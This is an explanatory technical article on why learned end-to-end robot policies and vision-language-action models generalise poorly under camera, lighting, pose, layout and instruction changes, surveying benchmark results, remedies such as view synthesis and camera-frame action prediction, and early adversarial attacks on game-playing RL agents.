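# Why learned end-to-end robot policies generalise poorly to perturbed inputs and changed task specifications

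## What an end-to-end policy is and what can change around it

An end-to-end policy is a single neural network that has learned to turn a robot's raw sensor data, mostly camera images, directly into movement commands. Researchers have used such policies to make robot arms fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes. The term also covers programs that learn to play video games from the pixels on the screen. These policies often succeed under the conditions they were trained in but fail when the camera moves, an object sits in a new place, the instruction is worded differently, or the designer changes what counts as success. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use a *distribution shift*. Almost every failure of this kind involves one, so explaining a particular failure requires identifying what changed and how the policy came to depend on it.

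### From sensors to motion

A conventional robot divides the work among separate programs. A perception module estimates the position of a bowl, for example, a planner computes a path for the gripper, and a controller drives the motors along that path. Engineers can read the estimate passed between modules, so when the robot misses the bowl they can find out whether the estimate or the path was wrong. An end-to-end policy has no such hand-over points, and training adjusts everything between the pixels and the command together.

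The idea dates back to at least 1988, when Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a three-layer network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a steering direction for a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to manipulation, the handling of objects. Its network had 92,000 parameters and computed the torques for a robot arm's seven joints from one camera's images and the arm's own joint readings.

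Levine and colleagues also tested whether training vision and control together helped. For a modular comparison, they first trained a vision network to locate the target and then trained the control layers on its estimates. With the target in positions familiar from training, the end-to-end policy fitted a block into a shape-sorting cube in 26 of 27 trials, while the modular version failed every time. With a coat hanger, which tolerates more error, the end-to-end policy succeeded in all 18 trials and the modular version in 10. The position estimates were off by about a centimetre, but the harder tasks allowed only a few millimetres of error. One small vision network is a weak representative of modular robotics, so the result is limited evidence against pipelines in general, though it helps explain why researchers wanted to move away from them. The team also reported that their end-to-end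 policies tended to do poorly when the backdrop changed drastically.

Current policies take in more and put out more. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, use what is now a common arrangement. The *observation* at time $t$, written $o_t$, consists of two or three colour images and the angles of the robot's joints, and a written instruction $\ell$ comes with it. The output may be a single *action*, for instance seven numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to close it. It may also be an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions that the network produces all at once. In symbols, the policy is a conditional probability distribution,

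$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $a_{t:t+H}$ for a chunk of $H$ actions starting at time $t$. It is a distribution because several actions may be equally good. A gripper can take a bowl by its left rim or by its right rim, and the average of those two grasps closes on air.

The policy then controls the robot in a loop. In π0, a chunk has 50 actions. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, the network reads the camera images, computes for about 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card and outputs one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 25 actions, so a new cycle starts every half second with fresh images. Slower arms, which take 20 commands a second, carry out 16 actions over 0.8 seconds. Within a chunk, the robot runs open-loop, meaning no new image affects its motion. If someone slides the bowl away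 just after a chunk begins, the arm keeps reaching for the old spot until the next cycle.

Some conventional engineering remains between the network and the motors. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), a later model from the same company, passes the network's output to a simple PD controller, a feedback rule that pushes each joint toward its target position. In current usage, "end-to-end" therefore means that one network maps images to target movements, though it doesn't always set the motor currents directly.

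### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the images, the joint angles and the commands. Many such demonstrations make up a dataset $D$. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big].$$

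Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, given the images and instructions that accompanied them. The average is only over $D$, so two policies that agree on every recorded situation get the same score, however differently they behave in situations that $D$ lacks.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the demonstrator with a score. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward $r$ at each step, and training shifts the weights toward behaviour that collects more of it:

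$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $T$ is the length of an attempt, and $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions that results when the policy acts. This average runs over situations that the policy itself brings about, including its own mistakes, so an RL agent practises recovering from them. An imitating policy gets such practice only if the demonstrations contain recoveries. But the RL agent practises only in the training environment and under the training reward.

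Most current manipulation policies learn mainly by imitation. RL plays a smaller part. Ai and colleagues, for example, added episodes collected by RL-trained robots to their dataset, then trained the network on them with the same likelihood objective as the human demonstrations. Much of the classic evidence that learned policies are brittle comes from RL agents in video games. Games can supply the huge number of attempts that RL needs, which Levine and colleagues judged impractical on a physical robot, and they let an experimenter change one element of a level while leaving the rest alone. The game-playing agents and the robot policies are both networks that map pixels to actions, but their training signals differ, so a finding about the agents needs further argument before it can be applied to robot arms.

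### Vision-language-action models

Current work centres on policies called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs actions. They hope that a model that already links the word "bowl" to many pictures of bowls will not need robot data for each bowl.

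*OpenVLA* (2024) turns a language model into a controller in the most literal way. It divides the range of each of the seven action numbers into 256 bins and assigns the bins to the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary. The model then moves the arm one step by outputting seven of these entries. π0 instead adds a smaller set of weights, the "action expert", which starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk of continuous movements. This technique, flow matching, is related to the diffusion method behind many image generators.

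Four models recur in the evidence on robots:

- OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations. It takes one camera image and puts out one action at a time, about six per second. Its weights are public, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that numerous later projects build on it. One of these is OpenVLA-OFT, from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which switched the model to chunks of continuous actions.
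- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data.
- π0.5, its successor, first puts out a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the action chunk for that subtask.
- *GR00T N1* (2025) is NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, with 2.2 billion parameters. It joins a vision-language module to an action module that works by diffusion.

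### LIBERO and its nearly identical tests

Black and colleagues remarked in the π0.5 paper that developers still typically evaluated VLAs in surroundings that closely matched the training data. The most widely used benchmark, LIBERO, is a case in point. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each has a written instruction, a starting arrangement of objects and a success test made of logical statements, for instance that the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it. People recorded 50 demonstrations of every task by remote control. VLA developers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each:

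| Suite | Constant across the ten tasks | Different from task to task |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects, and the job of putting a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls to take, given by its location |
| Object | The layout, and the job of picking up and placing | The object to move |
| Goal | The objects and their positions | What the robot has to do with them |
| Long | No single element | Objects, layouts and goals, in longer tasks |

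Liu and colleagues designed the suites to study lifelong learning. A robot learns ten tasks one after another, and the experimenter measures how well it learns each new one and how much it forgets of the old ones. Testing a robot on tasks it has practised makes sense for that purpose. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the benchmark this way, with π0 and a later GR00T model.

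Most VLA developers kept the benchmark's tests but stopped training on its tasks in sequence. The OpenVLA team *fine-tuned* its model on a suite, meaning it trained the finished model further on this smaller dataset, with demonstrations of all ten tasks available at once. It then ran 500 trials on the same ten tasks, using the benchmark's original starting arrangements. Liu and colleagues had placed the interesting differences, in layout, object and goal, between tasks, so the training set now includes all of them.

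What remains of the gap between training and test is small. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, spell it out by describing a task through its instruction $\ell$, visual surroundings $W$, objects $O$, starting arrangement $R_0$ and success test $G$. With a prime for the test version, a standard LIBERO test satisfies

$$\ell'=\ell,\quad W'=W,\quad O'=O,\quad G'=G,\quad R_0'\approx R_0.$$

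Only the starting arrangement varies, and only slightly. In Liu and colleagues' example scene file, the bowl starts somewhere in a square 0.05 simulator units wide, always at the same rotation. The plate starts in its own small square, centred a quarter of a unit away.

A policy that had memorised one reach for each instruction, with slight corrections, could do well on such a test, and so could a policy that locates the bowl each time. Many models now score above 90% on LIBERO, but that score does not show which kind of policy a model has learned. It shows that the model can repeat known tasks with small variations, which is a real achievement for a robot arm but far from evidence of generalisation.

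### One bowl, one plate and several kinds of change

Take a robot that has learned from demonstrations to put a bowl on a plate, in one kitchen, on a blue tablecloth.

A *nuisance change* alters the policy's input but not the action required. Examples include replacing the blue cloth with a red one, dimming the light, and rewording "put the bowl on the plate" as "set the bowl down on the plate". Moving the camera is also a nuisance change, although it alters nearly every pixel, because the bowl, the plate and the arm are still in the same places and the gripper has to make the same movement.

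A *counterfactual change* is a change of scene or instruction that makes a different action the right one. Sliding the bowl to the other side of the plate with the camera fixed is one example, and asking for the bowl on the stove in an unchanged scene is another. Sliding the bowl changes far fewer pixels than moving the camera does, and the new instruction changes none, yet in both cases the old motion is now wrong.

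A good policy must keep its output steady under nuisance changes and alter it under counterfactual ones, so a test with only nuisance changes can make a bad policy look good. For example, a policy that ignored the instruction entirely would pass every test of paraphrased instructions. In practice, when Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

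The boundary is not always clear. Zhou and colleagues list size among an object's non-essential attributes, along with colour and texture, but a much larger bowl may need a different grasp, which would change the required action. Classifying a change correctly therefore requires knowledge of the task and the gripper as well as the image.

The task can also change. A *task specification* is the reward function, goal or instruction that defines success. Suppose the household now wants the bowl placed upside down on the plate to dry. If someone gives a VLA that instruction, the new specification is part of its input, and this is a counterfactual change like the request for the stove. The policy may still fail, but it has the information it needs.

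An RL policy for a single task usually has no input that specifies the task. The reward $r$ shapes the weights during training, but it is not an input to the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$. If the designer rewrites the reward so that only upside-down bowls count, the policy receives the same images and produces the same actions as before. Better vision would not help, because nothing in the kitchen looks different. The designer has to either add an input that specifies the goal and train the policy to use it, or retrain the old policy under the new reward.

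## Changes of camera, lighting and starting pose

In a standard LIBERO test, the camera, the lighting and the arm's starting pose are the same as in training. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) changed such conditions one at a time and measured how far the success rates of ten LIBERO-trained models fell. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose severely reduced many models' success rates, while a new background usually reduced them much less.

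### Seven changes, one at a time

Fei and colleagues generated 500 variants of each LIBERO suite for each of seven kinds of change, 14,000 altered tasks in all:

- **Camera:** a new viewpoint for the external camera, the one that looks at the robot from outside. It may stand up to twice as far away, sit 15° to 75° around the scene, or tilt by 2° to 10°.
- **Arm pose:** different joint angles at the start.
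- **Noise:** blur, fog, or distortion like that of textured glass.
- **Layout:** extra objects on the table, or a new position for the object to pick up.
- **Lighting:** a different colour, direction, highlight or shadow.
- **Instruction:** longer or more roundabout wording.
- **Background:** new textures for the walls, floor and tabletop.

The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the ten models. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as compressed, discrete codes. UniVLA predicts abstract actions, which a small decoder turns into commands for a particular robot. The last row averages the losses of all ten models.

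| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm pose | Noise | Layout | Lighting | Instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
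| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| Average loss in points, ten models | – | 62 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 23 |

π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a changed arm pose. OpenVLA-OFT held up better, at 59.7% and 37.2%, but both figures are far below the 92.4% it reached in front of a new background.

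The models differed widely around these averages. Changes of lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 11 points and the original OpenVLA's by 72. Changes of camera lowered π0-FAST's score by 19 points and π0's by 78, although the two models differ mainly in how they encode actions. Fei and colleagues attribute both models' robustness to their varied training data, but that can't explain such a large gap between them. The small average drop from rewording the instruction is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because some models largely ignored the instruction, as a later section describes.

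RIPT-VLA, another of the ten, takes OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained by imitation, and adds a round of reinforcement learning in the simulator. Its success rate is within three points of OpenVLA-OFT's under every kind of change, so in this case reinforcement learning in familiar scenes did not visibly improve robustness to unfamiliar ones.

Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which fits a 2° tilt but not a camera moved 75° around the table. But smaller shifts can do as much damage. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on tasks from RLBench, another simulated benchmark, with a single external camera and no wrist camera. The policy succeeded in about 65.3% of trials from the training view but in only 6.3% after the camera had turned by 15°, even though the whole scene was still in view.

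### Why geometry costs more than appearance

Li and colleagues trace this fragility to a change of coordinates that the network has to learn implicitly. An image shows where things are relative to the camera, but a standard VLA has to put out movements relative to the robot's base. If a point has position $p_c$ in the camera's coordinates, its position in the base's coordinates is

$$p_b = R\,p_c + \tau,$$

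where $R$ is a rotation and $\tau$ is the offset between the two origins. A movement is the difference between two points, so $\tau$ cancels:

$$\Delta p_b = R\,\Delta p_c.$$

The policy receives neither $R$ nor $\tau$ as an input. With one fixed camera, both are constant during training, so the network can encode them in its weights. The rule it learns for converting image positions into arm movements is then valid only for that camera.

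If the camera turns 15° around the table, the old rule produces a movement that points 15° away from the right one. Even if the network locates the bowl perfectly in the image, a 20-centimetre reach ends about 5 centimetres off ($2 \times 20 \times \sin 7.5°$), which is enough to miss the rim. The policy can correct its course as new images arrive, but it converts them into movements by the same rule.

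A new tablecloth does not change $R$. The policy still has to pick out the bowl against an unfamiliar pattern, but its pretraining on internet images should help it do so. Those images contain no information about where a particular laboratory mounted its camera relative to its robot.

Unlike moving the camera, changing the arm's starting pose changes the path the gripper has to take. If it starts 10 centimetres further left, it must move differently to reach the bowl. The demonstrations cover only a narrow band of gripper positions on the way to each object. A policy can reproduce them by learning which movement usually follows which image, without learning to work out a path from any starting position. A poor first movement then takes the arm even further from the demonstrated positions.

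In one test of what the policies relied on, Fei and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that lacked the wrist camera. The version without it succeeded less often when the external camera was moved (16.8% against 59.7%) and when the lighting was changed (68.2% against 85.8%). The wrist camera helps because it travels with the gripper and shows the object at close range, and because Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, which left the wrist view intact. When the arm started in a different pose, the version without the wrist camera did slightly better (43.7% against 37.2%), perhaps because a changed pose also changes what the wrist camera sees at the start.

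Another test replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera image was black. When only the external view was black, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. These policies clearly depend on vision, but they can often complete a task with the wrist view alone.

These policies may not use vision to find the target object. Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into extra objects and moved targets. For π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA and two others, extra objects reduced success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it greatly. A policy that reached for the usual spot would show the same pattern, because extra objects elsewhere on the table would not disturb it but it would miss a target that had moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. The 30-point average drop for layout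 changes combines the two cases, so it understates the effect of moving the target.

### Two changes at once

A robot that moves to another room gets a new background, new lighting and a new camera position at the same time. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and defined a measure of how the two changes combine.

Let $s_{ab}$ be the success rate, where $a$ is 1 if the first change is present and 0 if not, and $b$ does the same for the second. With equal numbers of trials in the four conditions, the share of all successes that comes from each condition is

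$$p_{ab} = \frac{s_{ab}}{s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11}}.$$

The measure is the covariance of the two changes among the successful trials:

$$\Delta = p_{11} - (p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11}).$$

A negative value means that successes under both changes are rarer than they would be if the changes acted independently.

In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of trials with no changes, 57.3% with the camera moved, 39.1% with the arm pose changed, and 19.05% with both changed. These rates add up to 212.55, so the share of successes under both changes is $19.05/212.55 = 0.090$. Including the trials with both changes, the share with a moved camera is $(57.3 + 19.05)/212.55 = 0.359$ and the share with a changed pose is $(39.1 + 19.05)/212.55 = 0.274$. The product of these two shares is 0.098, and subtracting it from 0.090 gives $\Delta \approx -0.009$ before rounding the shares.

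$\Delta$ is hard to interpret by itself, but it is zero exactly when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, meaning the second change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the first is present. If the effects of camera and arm pose were independent in this sense, the success rate with both changes would be 23.1%. The observed rate is 19.05%, about four points lower.

The interaction between camera and background is larger. A new background alone lowered success by about 11 points in this experiment, to 85.75%. With the camera moved, it lowered success by nearly 20 points, from 57.3% to 37.7%, below the predicted 50.6%. A change that has a small effect in a single-factor test can have a large effect when combined with another change.

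Fei and colleagues report negative values for all 15 pairs, 12 of them statistically significant. They infer that generalisation cannot be decomposed into separate factors. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model, and for many pairs the independence prediction was only a few points too high. But it was too high for every pair, so results from testing one change at a time overestimate how well a policy will perform when it is moved to a new place.

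### Training on altered scenes

The most direct remedy is to train on the changes. Fei and colleagues replayed the actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 new demonstrations without a human operator. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on these and tested it on 10,030 altered tasks, after removing the tasks that all or most models could already solve.

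Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera and from 78.6% to 89.3% with noisy images, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed arm pose.

The camera angles in the new training data were only 5° from those in the test, so the 92.8% camera result measures how well the policy interpolates between familiar views. It is useful evidence that the network can handle many cameras at once, but only weakly indicates how the policy would perform with cameras in positions that the training data don't cover.

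The gain for arm pose is small because the method replays recorded actions, which works only if the old action is still correct, as when only the tablecloth or camera position changes. If the arm starts elsewhere or the bowl has moved, the recorded motion misses. Fei and colleagues left such cases out of the training set because they could not generate reliable demonstrations for them automatically. This simple augmentation therefore covers nuisance changes, but counterfactual changes still require new demonstrations or a planner that can produce them.

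### Correcting for the camera

If the trouble lies in the conversion from image to movement, a developer can also try to repair the conversion and leave the rest of the policy alone. *AnyCamVLA*, by Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, does this at the input, by redrawing each new image as the training camera would have seen it. The robot runs through four steps in each control cycle:

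1. The cameras take pictures from their current positions.
2. A view-synthesis network receives the pictures, together with the positions and lens settings of the current and the original cameras. From these it generates the images that the original cameras would have taken.
3. The VLA, with its weights unchanged, computes an action from the synthetic images.
4. The robot carries out the action.

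The view-synthesis network has 171 million parameters, about a twentieth of π0.5's size, and takes about 37 milliseconds to generate two views. Training it requires pictures of scenes from several angles but no robot action data.

On LIBERO, Heo and colleagues moved the external camera by small, medium and large amounts, with the largest changes including shifts of up to 15 centimetres and rotations of up to 60°. Plain π0.5 succeeded in 92.4%, 72.2% and 45.0% of trials at the three levels. With the redrawn images it reached 96.4%, 94.8% and 92.5%. This also supports the geometric explanation, because restoring the original view recovered most of the policy's success without changing its weights.

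Fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations from 50 camera positions also worked, though less well than redrawing the images, averaging 87.2% against 94.5%. But it lowered success under small shifts from 92.4% to 87.6%, and performance from the original view declined with further training. When Heo and colleagues fine-tuned on extra views of only one task, success from new views fell on the other nine. Robustness to the camera did not transfer between tasks, which is what one would expect if the network stores the conversion separately for each familiar scene.

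The quality of the redrawn image matters a great deal. On the suite of long tasks, the result with no correction was 49.0%. Warping the picture as if the whole scene lay flat on the table lowered it to 31.7%, and using the view-synthesis network before Heo and colleagues had adapted it to simulated images lowered it to 33.2%. Reprojecting the scene with exact depth measurements raised it to 81.1%, and the adapted network raised it to 88.6%.

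On a real arm, Heo and colleagues replaced one of two camera views with a view from a new position and ran four tasks ten times each. The uncorrected π0.5 brought the gripper close to the object but then failed to grasp or place it precisely. With the correction, it succeeded about as often as it did from the training view. The method requires the exact position of every camera, which they obtained for a handheld camera from printed markers on the table. It can also fail when something hides part of the scene or when a single camera is far from the original viewpoint, and its delay of roughly 30 milliseconds per frame could matter in fast tasks.

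Li and colleagues' remedy, CamVLA, changes the policy's output and does not need the camera's position during use. One part of the network predicts the movement in the camera's coordinates, $\Delta p_c$, so that "left in the image" always corresponds to the same direction of movement. A second, small part uses the same image to estimate the camera's orientation relative to the robot, $R$. A fixed calculation then converts the movement to the robot's coordinates, $\Delta p_b = R\,\Delta p_c$, and converts the gripper's rotation to match. The extra part adds 0.2% to π0's parameters and about a millisecond to its computing time.

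In simulation, Li and colleagues trained on views 15° apart, from −90° to 90°, and tested on the angles in between. CamVLA raised π0's success rate from 33.2% to 51.4%. Supplying the true camera position instead of the estimate raised it only to 52.3%, so errors in the estimate had little effect. With training views 45° apart, success was only 26.3% even with the true position. A correct $R$ is not enough, because objects look different from an unfamiliar angle and the network has to recognise them before it can move toward them.

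Li and colleagues also ran five household tasks on a real arm, with training demonstrations from five camera positions. They then turned the test cameras away from those positions. Average success in per cent was:

| Model | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

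CamVLA is better in every column, but its advantage is already about 16 points at 0°, where the camera hasn't moved. Between 0° and 15°, π0 loses 47 points without CamVLA and 50 with it. The separation seems to make mixed-view demonstrations easier to learn from, which raises scores at every angle without making the drop much smaller. The error in the estimated camera orientation also grows from 2.5° to 9.4° as the camera turns. Li and colleagues report that both versions did too poorly beyond 15° to be worth testing, and they left out wrist cameras.

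### Policies trained on varied real-world data

Most of this evidence comes from policies trained on a few dozen simulated tasks with one fixed set of cameras. Their training data included no other camera views, so the results may not apply to a generalist policy trained on varied real scenes. Li and colleagues' robot experiment only partly addresses this concern, because it used just five training views. Better tests use policies fine-tuned on DROID, a large open dataset of real-robot demonstrations with an unusually wide range of viewpoints.

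*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for such tests, called ★-Gen. It classifies a change as visual if it alters the initial images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can belong to more than one class, and behavioural changes are the counterfactual ones. The taxonomy also has 22 finer categories. Gao and colleagues applied it in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. One main finding was that open-source VLAs often performed poorly under semantic changes, despite their pretraining on internet text.

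*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) applies 14 of these categories, plus lighting, to three DROID-trained models: π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. The team built a realistic simulation of the DROID robot and checked it against the physical one in nearly 800 matched pairs of real and simulated runs, covering seven tasks and five kinds of visual and behavioural change. Progress in the simulator correlated strongly with progress in the laboratory. They then ran each model about 4,000 times in simulation across ten tasks, scoring each run from 0 to 1 by how many stages of the task the robot completed, such as reaching, grasping and lifting.

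Sedlacek and colleagues ranked the 15 changes by the root mean square of the difference each made to average progress, across every pairing of model and task. An unfamiliar object had the largest effect. A new position for the object had the second largest, lowering progress by 0.12 for both π0 and π0-FAST. Extra objects came third, the camera eighth, lighting fourteenth, and blur and contrast last. They suggest that lighting and blur matter less because the DROID images are varied and the models start from pretrained vision-language models.

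The camera thus drops from the top of the list to the middle when the training data contain many viewpoints. In some cases a new viewpoint improved progress. The ranking ignores the direction of an effect, so an improvement raises the camera's rank as much as a loss of the same size. Extra objects had little effect on several LIBERO-trained models but were among the most disruptive changes here. One possible reason is that a policy has to search for the target when it cannot rely on the target being in its usual place, and it can find the wrong object.

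Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, also tested DROID-trained policies in a realistic simulator. On their 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials, π0-FAST in 15.5% and π0 in 5.0%. The order of the four policies for which they had both kinds of result matched that of RoboArena, a programme of real-world evaluations. For a closer look at single changes, they used two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. Success rates in per cent were:

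| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting (four kinds) | 90–100 | 70–100 | 0–70 |
| Background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95 | 55 | 22.5 |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

π0.5 handled a moved external camera as well as it handled a new background, so the critic has a point, at least for the strongest model on easy tasks. Yang and colleagues describe the models in general as robust to lighting, but π0 failed every trial with strong shadows or overexposure. Part of the loss from moving the objects may also be a matter of the arm's reach, since success peaked for objects about half a metre from the robot.

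All three models are more sensitive to moving the wrist camera than to moving the external one. Heo and colleagues found the same on LIBERO's long tasks, where π0.5 averaged 49.0% with the external camera moved and 28.6% with the wrist camera moved, and a shift of 3 centimetres could halve its success. The wrist camera looked like a safeguard in Fei and colleagues' tests because they did not move it. It makes a policy less dependent on the external camera but strongly dependent on how the wrist camera itself is mounted.

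On real hardware, changes of geometry also do not always reduce success more than changes of appearance. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* reports a test in which a real robot picked up cookies. Success fell from 66.7% to 26.7% with either a new background or a moved camera. The results come in steps of 20 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels, which suggests about five trials per level, so differences of this size are uncertain. But the robot had to tell similar-looking cookies apart, and when appearance identifies the target, a change of appearance can plausibly do as much harm as a change of view.

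There is much less evidence about how generalists handle changes to the arm's starting pose, which rivalled the camera as the most damaging change on LIBERO. ★-Gen has no category for it, and neither Sedlacek and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues varied it. In the cookie test, changing the starting pose lowered success from 66.7% to 40.0%, a smaller loss than from changing the camera or the background. The supplement attributes the smaller loss to the diversity of the training data.

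## Input changes chosen to cause failure

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small input change chosen to make the policy fail, unlike the camera and lighting changes in the previous section, which a robot might encounter by accident. It can change the policy's action even when it is too small to see, because a network sums over thousands of inputs, and thousands of tiny shifts can all push the sum in the same direction.

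### Why invisible changes add up

Suppose a policy scores an action with a linear function of its inputs, $g(x) = w^\top x$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w_i$ is its weight. An attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$, so the policy receives $x + \eta$ with $|\eta_i| \le \epsilon$. The score then shifts by

$$w^\top \eta = \sum_i w_i \eta_i \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

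The attacker reaches this limit by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative weight, each by the full $\epsilon$, so $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$.

Agents that play Atari console games typically take in the last four frames in greyscale at 84 × 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 inputs. Suppose $g$ is a weighted sum of these inputs that measures how far the preferred action's score leads the runner-up's. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values sum to about 282. Changing each input by $\epsilon = 1/255$, a single step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, can then shift $g$ by up to $282/255 \approx 1.1$. An attacker who changes each input in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight can therefore erase any lead smaller than 1.1.

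Random changes of the same size have far less effect because most of them cancel. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is $\epsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{28{,}224} \approx 0.0066$, which is 168 times smaller than the shift when the signs are chosen to match the weights.

A deep network isn't linear, but an attacker can treat it as linear close to the current image. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be a loss that grows as the output moves away from $y$, the action that the policy currently prefers. Its gradient takes the place of $w$:

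$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. It needs only one gradient calculation per image, and it works because deep networks often behave almost linearly over large regions of input space.

### The first attacks on game-playing agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), at about the same time as Kos and Song. They trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with three RL algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C) and attacked the best ones. In many cases, changes limited to $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the score by half or more. This limit is a quarter of one grey level, so saving the altered frame as an ordinary image would erase the attack.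 The attacker therefore has to write directly into the network's input, which requires much more access than holding something up in front of a camera.

The researchers also tried concentrating the same total amount of change in a few pixels. In Pong, the most effective change of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For a given total amount of change, concentrated changes like this lowered scores the most.

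These attackers knew the target network's weights, which is called the *white-box* setting. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker trains a separate agent on the same game, computes perturbations for that agent and uses them on the target. Huang and colleagues found that black-box attacks were weaker, especially when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but still did significant damage in most games. The vulnerability therefore can't be due just to one network's particular weights. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes later work in which agents trained on different games also shared adversarial directions, and interprets this as a sign of approximately linear structure in what they learn.

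### An opponent that wins by lying down

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can rarely edit a robot's sensor data. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) limits the attacker to controlling another body in the victim's environment. The experiments used games between two simulated humanoids, in which each agent receives the exact joint positions of both bodies instead of camera images. The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze a victim's weights and used RL to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, without giving the opponent access to those weights.

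In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial blocker won 86%, even though it never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting value. The normal blocker's win rate then rose from 47% to 78%, but against the adversarial blocker, the runner won 99% of games. The adversarial blocker's posture had therefore made the runner fail entirely through what the runner observed. Those observations were already exact, so better sensors would not have helped.

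The team also recorded the victim network's activations and fitted a statistical model to those from games against a normal opponent. They then measured how probable the activations from other games were under that model. The adversary induced the least probable activations, which were also more scattered than those induced by an opponent making random movements.

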